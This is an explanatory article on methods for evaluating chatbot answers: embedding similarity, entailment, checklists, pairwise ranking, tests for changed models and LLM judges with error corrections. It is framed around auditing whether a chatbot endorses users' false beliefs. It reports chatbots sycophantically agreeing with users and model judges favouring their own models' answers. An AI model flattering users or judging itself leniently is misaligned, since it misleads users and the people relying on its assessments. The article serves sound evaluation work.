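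A small language model also scored each response from 0 to 1 on six kinds of bias, and the paid model's scores were the highest overall. The average for religious bias was 0.65, which is hard to believe for advice on topics such as sleep and acne. The six scores rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 within topics, so they probably measure much the same thing. Scherr advises treating them as associations, not confirmed bias. The audit didn't measure accuracy, and reading ease is no substitute for it, because the two replies about ibuprofen have nearly the same reading-ease scores (73 and 72).

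### Sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists a and b, each with D numbers, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_D b_D) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the square root of a₁² + … + a_D². With only two numbers each, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

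Comparing embeddings catches many paraphrases that word overlap misses. It works well for sorting thousands of responses by topic or finding off-topic ones. Correct answers can also be more similar to the reference on average. In *From Small to Large* (2026), medical answers that a model judge marked correct had an average similarity of 0.695 to the reference, compared with 0.284 for those it marked wrong.

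Embedding similarity can miss a negation, though. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One widely used model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of nine models, eight scored the negation higher and the ninth gave a tie. Embedding models did better on a larger set of sentences. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored closer than the negation in about 77% of cases, which is still too unreliable for comparing medical advice.

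These results probably differ from those of *From Small to Large* because the mistakes are of a different kind. An answer about the wrong disease gets a low similarity score because it uses different vocabulary, while one that recommends the right drug at ten times the dose does not. *From Issues to Insights* (2026) rejected both overlap and embedding measures partly because they missed differences such as "50MB" against "500MB".

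Longer texts can make the problem worse, since one changed word is a smaller part of the whole. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of words or parts of words, has the same weakness. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write medical conclusions from real evidence and from evidence that the researchers had reversed. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 0.855 with the real evidence and 0.845 with the reversed. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a completely wrong mathematics answer scored 0.70. Every model's average BERTScore in that study was between 64% and 71%, while a model judge's averages were as far apart as 31% and 84%.

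A similarity of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, every model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 99%, and less than half a percentage point separated the highest from the lowest. Before using an embedding model, the consumer group could test it by comparing some of its own answers with a harmless rewording and a negation of each. If the scores for rewordings and negations overlap, the group can't use the model to tell whether the advice has changed.

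### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It is usually a small language model trained on labelled pairs of sentences. Unlike cosine similarity, its result depends on the order of the texts. For example, the pharmacist's answer supports the old version's claim that the combination isn't safe, but the old version's reply doesn't support the pharmacist's answer, because the reply doesn't mention the kidneys.

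Researchers can run an entailment model in both directions to check whether two responses agree. To check whether a response is correct, they put the reference first. Kim and colleagues compared entailment with BERTScore and another embedding method on 50 pairs of responses about digital security, and entailment came closest to their own judgement.

The method can mislead when a response contains more than the reference. If a chatbot adds that the man could try a heat pad, the pharmacist's sentence neither supports nor contradicts this, so the result is "neutral" even though the advice may be good. Long responses are also a problem, because a single label for 400 words can't show that nine statements are right and the tenth is dangerous.

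### Splitting responses into claims

To find that tenth statement, researchers can split the response into separate claims and check each one against the reference. They can then calculate

precision = supported claims / all claims in the response,

recall = reference claims that the response includes / all claims in the reference.

If a response makes ten claims and nine are supported, its precision is 90%. If the reference contains six claims and the response covers three, its recall is 50%. Low precision indicates unsupported statements, and low recall indicates omissions.

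*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested this approach by planting increasing numbers of factual errors in correct answers. A good method should give lower scores as the errors increase. Scores from methods that split the answer into sentences and classified each one tracked the number of errors more closely than scores from model judges that assessed the whole answer. One combination, which used a freely available language model to split the answer and a small entailment model to check the sentences, did well at low cost.

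Splitting a response into claims works well for long factual responses with a thorough reference, but a claim can lose its condition. For example, "You can take ibuprofen if your doctor agrees" becomes dangerous advice if the software cuts it after "ibuprofen". The formulas also weight every claim equally, so a wrong dose lowers precision as much as a wrong pharmacy opening time.

### Checklists

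With a checklist, researchers list what a good response should contain and ask a yes-or-no question about each item, rather than checking everything the response contains. Chacón Sartori did this for emotional-support chatbots. For the ibuprofen question, researchers might ask whether the response warns against the combination, mentions the kidneys, and suggests another painkiller. The old version passes one of the three checks and the new version passes none.

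Checklists work best when many wordings are acceptable but experts agree on the essential points. They miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. For example, a response could pass all three points and still suggest naproxen, which is in the same drug family as ibuprofen and carries the same risk to the kidneys.

Kim and colleagues used checklists to score responses to 270 security and privacy questions. GPT 5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 each wrote a checklist for every question, and two researchers reviewed all 540 and merged each pair into one. Five models then answered every question ten times. Three models scored each response from 1 to 10 with the checklist as a guide, and the researchers averaged the three scores because some models favoured their own responses.

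The researchers also measured whether the ten responses to each question agreed with one another. For each point on the checklist, the scoring models copied out the sentences that addressed it. An entailment model then compared these sentences for all 45 pairs of responses. If the average entailment score was above 0.5, the researchers counted the question as consistently answered.

| Model | Average quality (1–10) | Questions averaging at least 7 | Questions answered consistently |
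|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Llama 4 gave the worst answers, but a researcher who measured only whether responses differed would have ranked it first because it was the most consistent model. Its mistakes included reading "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline.

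Good responses can also contradict each other. Kim and colleagues describe two answers from Claude 4.7 to a user who thought that HTTPS, the encrypted connection behind a browser's padlock symbol, makes a website safe. Both scored at least 9. One said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and confirms the site's domain name, and the other said it guarantees only encryption. In another case, two highly rated Gemini 3.1 answers agreed on the default file permissions in Linux, but only one recommended stricter settings for private files.

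Neither checklist score could reveal these differences, because the models scored one response at a time. Both HTTPS answers told the user that the padlock doesn't make a site safe, so he would probably act the same way after reading either, but the Linux answers could lead to different settings on a real computer. It is unclear how the HTTPS example relates to the study's data, because the main text presents it as two runs of Claude 4.7, while the appendix that prints the answers says that its examples come from outside the formal evaluation.

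The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. Suppose seven of ten responses say that a setting is safe and three say that it isn't. Each pair of responses scores 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The seven form 21 agreeing pairs and the three form 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree and the average score is 0.53. The question counts as consistently answered, although three users in ten would get the opposite advice from the rest. The percentages in the last column may overstate how often users can rely on getting the same answer. Reporting the share of pairs that contradict each other would reveal such cases.

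### Choosing between two responses

Sometimes there is no reference or agreed checklist, for example when judging which of two condolence letters is kinder. People or a model judge can then read the two responses side by side and choose the better one. This is often easier than scoring each one.

To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each chatbot a strength w, and the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j is

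P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

Software finds the chatbot strengths that best fit the recorded choices. Suppose chatbot A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 75 of 100 with C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 3 times as strong as C, so A is 4.5 times as strong as C. Even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A would win 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, of their comparisons. Researchers can therefore rank dozens of chatbots without testing every pair. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous responses, made the method popular for language models.

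Giving each chatbot a single strength is a simplification. The ranking depends on the mix of questions, as Petri's averages do. C might also beat A despite the prediction, so it is worth comparing some of those pairs directly.

A preference shows only which response is better by the standards of whoever chooses. A pharmacist would prefer the old version's reply about ibuprofen, but a man who has already bought the tablets might prefer the new version's. A chatbot can also rank first while giving bad advice, as long as its rivals do worse. The method suits the consumer group badly because the group wants to measure how often the chatbot endorses false beliefs, and people may like the responses that endorse them.

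### Testing whether two sets of responses differ

All these methods compare or score individual responses. A chatbot can give many different responses to the same question, so researchers may also want to know whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution, meaning that any given response is as likely in one as in the other. This helps them check whether a company serves the model it advertises, or whether a chatbot has changed since last month.

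Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that needs no reference answers. They send the same prompts to two sources many times and measure the similarity of every pair of responses to the same prompt. Their preferred measure, based on the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). The test then calculates

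MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of responses by adding the average similarity within each set and subtracting twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero, because responses should be about as similar between the sets as within them. If the averages are 6 and 7 within the sets and 4 between them, the result is 6 + 7 − 2 × 4 = 5.

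To test whether an MMD of 5 is larger than chance would produce, researchers can pool all the responses, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits reach 5, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered in known ways, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say they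 didn't share the results with any provider before publication.

The test doesn't show which source is better. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two sources. Two sources that fail in different ways can have a large MMD even if their scores are equally poor.

A large difference also doesn't have to reflect a change in meaning. The old and new replies about ibuprofen match in only two of 15 word positions, because the missing "not" moves every later word forward by one place. Adding a harmless word such as "really" would have the same effect. Because the Hamming measure responds to such details, it is good at detecting that something changed.

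With enough responses, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then repeated the question with the initials written as "R.A.". The share of "yes" answers rose from 87.0% to 94.8% across 168,700 runs of each question. The paper's text presents the dots as the only change, but the results caption gives the second question as "Was he a great man?", which may account for some of the rise.

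They ask the original question in several wordings that the user considers equivalent, and estimate the share of "yes" answers for each. A new question counts as different only if its share is far enough from every one of these. The consumer group could use the same method to compare versions. If the old version's endorsement rate ranges from 14% to 19% across harmless rewordings, a rate of 18% in the new version is no evidence of a meaningful change.

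Differences in settings cause a similar problem for tests of commercial services. Honest companies may serve the same model at different temperatures or with their own system prompts, and a strict test will flag them all. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm, adjusted the threshold of Gao and colleagues' test to allow for this variation. The adjusted test never detected a service that secretly sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

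Their own method first estimates the temperature that best fits all the responses together, then counts the responses that would still be very unlikely from the advertised model at that temperature. With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, it detected the substitute in at least 69% of trials in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitute in one of the other settings, where the developer itself served the previous release of the same model. The method also requires running a copy of the advertised model locally, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

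For those products, researchers can only compare new responses with ones they saved earlier. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes this cheaper by searching for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output. Its method detected changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only the returned text. These prompts are good for detecting that a model has changed, but they were chosen for their sensitivity and don't measure whether the chatbot's health advice has improved.

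## Scoring with a model judge and checking its errors

The consumer group put 200 questions to two versions of the chatbot, with and without the user's false belief, five times each. This produced 4,000 responses, too many to read by hand, so the group uses a model judge to decide which ones endorse the false belief. Good judges agree with people on most responses, but if a judge misreads one version's style more often than the other's, the group will measure a difference between the versions even if there is none.

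### Setting up the judge

The judge's prompt contains the response, the pharmacist's answer as a reference, the rubric and the format for the verdict. If the rubric uses a 1-to-10 scale for sycophancy, the judge must interpret what a 6 means. A yes-or-no item such as "Does the response say or imply that this combination is safe?" leaves less to interpret, as in Chacón Sartori's stricter rubric.

Model judges can still be unreliable when they score yes-or-no items. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) turned legal and technical requirements into lists of yes-or-no questions and tested four judges on 49 annotated responses. The judges agreed with the annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. All four models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones may be more consistent. The order of the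 scores on a rating scale can also affect a judge's ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list of scores to reduce this effect, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

Dussert also proposes scoring each response with several judges and sending it to a person when the scores differ by more than a set amount. This would direct human effort to the doubtful cases, but Dussert has not yet tested the rule. It would miss responses that all the judges score wrongly in the same way.

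The judge should quote the sentence behind its verdict so that a person can check it quickly. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) show how a label can mislead without its evidence. They gave AI agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers, and used simple rules to label whether an agent had checked the result. If the calculator returned 29 instead of 30 and the agent carried on with 30, the rule recorded no check because the agent hadn't used the calculator again. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each automatic label with its evidence and keeping any human correction beside the original label.

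Researchers should also hide the target's name from the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labelled as another model's, and the true source made almost no difference. The consumer group should therefore remove the chatbot's name wherever a response mentions it. It could also hide the user's message so that the judge doesn't know whether the user stated the false belief, but a response such as "Yes, that's right" makes no sense without the message.

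### Position, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two responses may prefer one because of its place in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges by showing them pairs of responses in both orders. Without position bias, a judge would pick the first response half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away.

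The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in that study. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on pairs of summaries, and the model's verdict changed with their order for 908 pairs. In 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second both times.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins twice, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. This removes the bias but can discard a lot of data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four older open-weight families, and 55.4% of the judges' verdicts reversed when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would reverse half the time, so position must have influenced many verdicts. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which also erased any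 real preference the judge had on those pairs. The consumer group avoids this problem by having its judge score one response at a time.

Evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in response length and the verdict for all 21 judges, and conclude that length bias is now small. These correlations are suspiciously low, because chance alone would typically produce values of about 0.02 if the researchers used all 2,391 comparisons in their benchmark. Their calculation may therefore have cancelled out part of the effect.

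Other studies found that model judges clearly preferred longer or more elaborate answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can be more complete.

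In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) controlled the content of answers by assembling them from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty phrases to some. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, though it marked down obvious padding. Llama 3.1 8B found, on average, only half of the five best answers in sets of 30. Most of the stronger judges found all five, although the researchers tested some of these judges on only one to three sets. Showing the answers in both orders didn't help the weaker judges, because they favored the elaborate answer in either position.

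Researchers cannot measure a model judge's length bias by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. When long answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor length, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues confirmed that 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which explanation was true. They could separate the two only by writing the same content in short and long forms or by adding trusted labels. A correction that assumes length is irrelevant to quality can do harm. On a set of real summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, it lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

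The consumer group could test its judge the same way, by shortening 50 responses without changing the advice and counting how many verdicts change.

### How much judges favour their own models

Simply counting how often a judge prefers its own model's answers won't reveal self-preference, because those answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

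self-preference = (average rank from the other judges) − (rank from the answer's own model).

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average. For example, if the others put the answer fifth on average and its own model puts it third, the self-preference is 2. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places in a ranking of eight, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions when the judges had no rubric. On another sample of 200 questions, it was 1.24 with the models' names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Hiding names and rewriting the rubric therefore do little to prevent self-preference.

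Awuni and colleagues found a similar effect between different models from the same family. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. Comparing how different judges treated the same answers showed a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A cruder measure, which compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. These figures were misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

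Other research suggests that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival's. When they replaced that answer with another model's similarly poor answer to the same question, the judge was often nearly as likely to vote for it. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by four earlier methods to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in their blind test after they controlled for the quality of the selections and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

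The results are easier to reconcile if judges favour familiar wording. Chae and colleagues used ready-written story elements in their test, so no model's style could show. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and that accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only an association, and a judge may also share its own model's opinions, such as which treatment is best. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing the judges with doctors' rankings, so their study doesn't show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

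A judge's self-preference will partly cancel out in a comparison of two versions of one company's chatbot if the judge favours both equally, but it can decide the result when the products come from different companies. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families, and Kim and colleagues averaged three judges in their security study because some favoured their own responses. The choice of judges still affects the results of a panel. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families.

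A panel also can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. So judges who agree with one another may all differ from people in the same way.

### Why an accurate judge can get a comparison wrong

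Researchers often justify a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. If only 20% of responses endorse a false belief, a judge that always answers "no" will agree with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A judge that always answers "no" has a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a common test for judges, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called ties, and this omission probably explains much of the rest.

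Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is accurate either. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, and the largest position bias. Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges at matching people's preferences but 20th at recognising objectively correct answers. The consumer group therefore has to check its judge on the responses in its own audit.

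Even a judge that does well on those responses overall may distort the comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows this with an identity that epidemiologists have long used for diagnostic tests. Let p be the true rate of the behaviour in one version's responses. The false-positive rate α is the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate β is the share of bad responses that it misses. In these terms, the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues gave for the rate a judge reports becomes

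reported rate = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Subtracting the true rate p gives the judge's bias for that version:

b = α(1 − p) − βp.

False positives push the reported rate up, and false negatives push it down. The reported contrast is therefore wrong by the difference between the two biases:

reported contrast − true contrast = b(new) − b(old).

Suppose both versions endorse the user's false belief 20% of the time and the judge flags all of these responses. It also wrongly flags 5% of the old version's harmless responses. The new version opens with more sympathetic phrases, which the judge mistakes for agreement, so it wrongly flags 15% of that version's harmless responses.

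| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Bias | 0.05 × 80% = 4 points | 0.15 × 80% = 12 points |
| Reported rate | 24% | 32% |

The audit reports an eight-point rise in sycophancy that didn't happen, even though the judge is right 92% of the time overall on equal numbers of responses from each version.

If a judge is better than chance and makes errors at the same rates on both versions, it understates the difference between them but gets its direction right. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses and misses 20% of bad ones, and the true rates of bad responses are 10% and 30%. The judge would flag 17% and 31% of responses, so a 20-point difference shrinks to 14. In general, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by 1 − α − β (here 0.7), where α is the rate of false flags and β is the rate of misses.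 If the error rates differ between versions, the judge can create a difference or reverse one.

### Crayton's test with invented entities

Crayton tested this on six models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 4B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. One condition was a neutral request to reconsider, while others pressured the model, for example by insisting that the film was real. Crayton counted how often a response contained a specific, unsupported claim about the invented entity.

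An automatic scorer applied fixed rules and passed ambiguous responses to a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Crayton compared the scorer's labels with those of a main rater, Mistral Large 3, and used MiniMax M3 as a second rater. Both raters were models, so a "false positive" in this study is a response that the scorer flagged and Mistral did not. Some of these disagreements may have been Mistral's errors.

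The first check used a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 from each condition. The scorer and the main rater both flagged 120 responses. The scorer alone flagged 18, and the main rater alone flagged 4. The F1 score, a common summary of accuracy that ignores correctly unflagged responses, was

F1 = (2 × 120) / (2 × 120 + 18 + 4) = 0.916.

This would normally be enough to justify using the scorer, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) in one condition to 33.3% (7 of 21) in another. These counts are small, and the differences across all six conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so they suggest that the scorer's error rate may vary by condition but don't establish it.

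Comparisons on matched cases provide stronger evidence. Crayton took 300 model-question pairs, gave each one four follow-up prompts, and had both raters label all 1,200 responses. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The certainty prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The pressure prompt also expressed this confidence, but added that the entity existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The assumption prompt told the model to assume that the entity existed and answer directly.

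| Difference in unsupported claims, in percentage points | Automatic scorer | Main rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Pressure minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Pressure minus assumption | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The apparent effect of expressing certainty fell from 9.3 points to 2.3 after correction, with an interval that includes zero. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). The second rater also found a difference of 2.3 points, so the overstatement probably doesn't come from one rater's habits. For pressure against neutral, the second rater's result was much closer to the scorer's than to the main rater's, so it is less clear that the scorer was wrong. The last contrast hardly changed.

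The two raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 labels (4.75%). That is enough to matter for a small effect, because changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference could reduce it to zero. Two models may also make the same mistakes. The study shows that the result depends on the scorer, but without human labels it can't establish the true size of the effect.

Crayton also rejected one comparison because the prompt in one condition told the model to treat the entity as real. This allowed hypothetical answers, so an invented detail might only mean that the model had followed the instruction. That condition would not be a fair baseline for measuring pressure even with a more accurate scorer.

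### Checking the judge against people

To check its own judge, the consumer group should have people label responses from both versions to the same questions. It might choose 100 questions at random and take one response from each version to the neutral and leading forms of each question, 400 in all. It can then calculate the contrast on these responses twice, once from the judge's labels and once from people's. If the judge's labels show a rise of eight points and people's show a rise of one, the headline result is in doubt, even if the judge is accurate overall.

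The sample should represent the responses in the study. Researchers often choose difficult cases because they reveal more mistakes, but error rates measured on such cases don't apply to ordinary responses. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on 550 mostly difficult responses, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. The group can study such cases to find out what causes the judge's errors, but should leave them out of its error-rate estimates.

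At least two people should label the responses independently, without knowing the version, the judge's verdict or the result the group expects. Their agreement indicates how clear the rubric is. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained researchers agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. When Adeniji and colleagues had people review labels for whether an agent had checked its calculator, kappa was only 0.29. If agreement between the group's pharmacists is that low, the group should clarify the rubric before blaming the judge.

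The number of labels needed depends on how small an error the audit must detect. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference in false-positive rates requires about 292 harmless responses per condition when the rates are around 20% to 30%. The matched test used 2,400 ratings, which would take people 40 hours at one minute each.

The group should repeat the check whenever it changes the rubric, the prompts or the judge. It should also record the judge's dated version, because a company can update the judge too.

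### Correcting the estimate

Once researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from disease screening and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges, reverses the formula for the reported rate:

estimated true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

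In the invented example, the correction gives (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 20% for the old version and (0.32 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 20% for the new one, so the false rise disappears. This works only because the correction uses each version's own error rates. If the group pooled its labels and used a false-positive rate of 10% for both, it would estimate 15.6% and 24.4%, increasing the false difference from 8.0 points to 8.9.

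Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so both methods wrongly showed a statistically significant lead for Qwen.

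Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate to −0.2 points, but with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. The interval was so wide because the estimator divides by Youden's J, which is the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Gemma's answers it was only 0.094, so the division multiplied any error in the other figures by more than ten. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also notes that the estimator assumes the judge does better than chance.

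*Prediction-powered inference* measures the judge's average error directly. The judge scores a large set of responses, and both people and the judge score a smaller random sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge flags 32% of 1,000 responses from the new version. People then label another 200 responses, drawn in the same way, and find the behaviour in 21%, while the judge flags 34% of them. The judge has overcounted by 13 points, so the estimate is 32 − 13 = 19%. If the judge missed no bad responses, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given a margin of 5.6 points, so using the judge has barely narrowed it.

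A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its scores are unreliable:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample).

Software chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 20% and a margin of about 4.3 points. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate comes to rely on people's labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that use automatic labels in a regression. It also finds that keeping the judge's probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can affect how precise the result is.

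PPI++ did better than the other methods on Fiedler's biology questions, but it still didn't do well. With Mistral Large as the judge, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler therefore advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between the models.

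A correction is too imprecise to use when its interval is wider than the effect researchers want to detect. Crayton's correction of the pressure contrast gave +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The interval was this wide because the correction relied on only 48 labelled responses per condition. In the PPI++ example, if two versions had similar margins, the difference between them would have a margin of about six points. The comparison could detect a ten-point rise in the endorsement rate but couldn't distinguish a four-point rise from no change. To detect the smaller rise, the group would need more human labels, because extra judge scores would barely narrow the interval.

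## Telling a real difference from chance variation

Suppose the consumer group has corrected for its judge's errors and still finds that the new version endorses false beliefs a few percentage points more often than the old one. Repeating the audit with different questions, or even the same ones, would give a slightly different gap. Before concluding that the new version is worse, the group has to estimate how much the gap varies by chance.

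### Where the variation comes from

The result depends on which 200 questions the group chose, how the chatbot answered them on that run, and how the judge scored the answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "data noise" for variation from the choice of questions and "prediction noise" for variation in the model's answers. It adds the two variances to get the total variance.

The judge adds a third term. If researchers ask n prompts k times each and have the judge score every response m times, the variance of the average score is

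variance = (P + R/k + J/(k × m)) / n,

where P is the variance between prompts, R the variance between runs of one prompt, and J the variance between judge calls on one response. The square root of the result is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

Take a version that endorses the false belief in 15% of responses, with invented values of 0.06 for P, 0.06 for R and 0.0075 for J:

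| Design | Responses | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, asked once | 200 | 200 | 2.52 points |
| The same, with five judge calls per response | 200 | 1,000 | 2.46 points |
| 200 prompts, asked five times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.92 points |
| 1,000 prompts, asked once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.13 points |

Adding prompts reduces the variation from prompts, runs and judging. Repeating the same prompts reduces only the variation from runs and judging, so even unlimited repeats of the 200 prompts would leave a standard error of 1.73 points. Extra judge calls reduce only the judge's random variation and don't correct a judge that misreads one version's style every time.

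Repeating each prompt reduces uncertainty more when researchers care only about the prompts they have. A town council that wants a chatbot to answer its own list of 300 questions correctly can ignore the variation between prompts, so repeats reduce all the remaining uncertainty.

### Comparing versions prompt by prompt

Take a simpler audit with 500 prompts, each asked once, in which a response passes if it corrects the user's false belief. Version A passes 400 prompts (80%) and version B passes 415 (83%). If each version had received its own random set of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

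√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 500) = 0.0245,

or about 2.5 points. The three-point difference is only 1.2 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +7.8 points.

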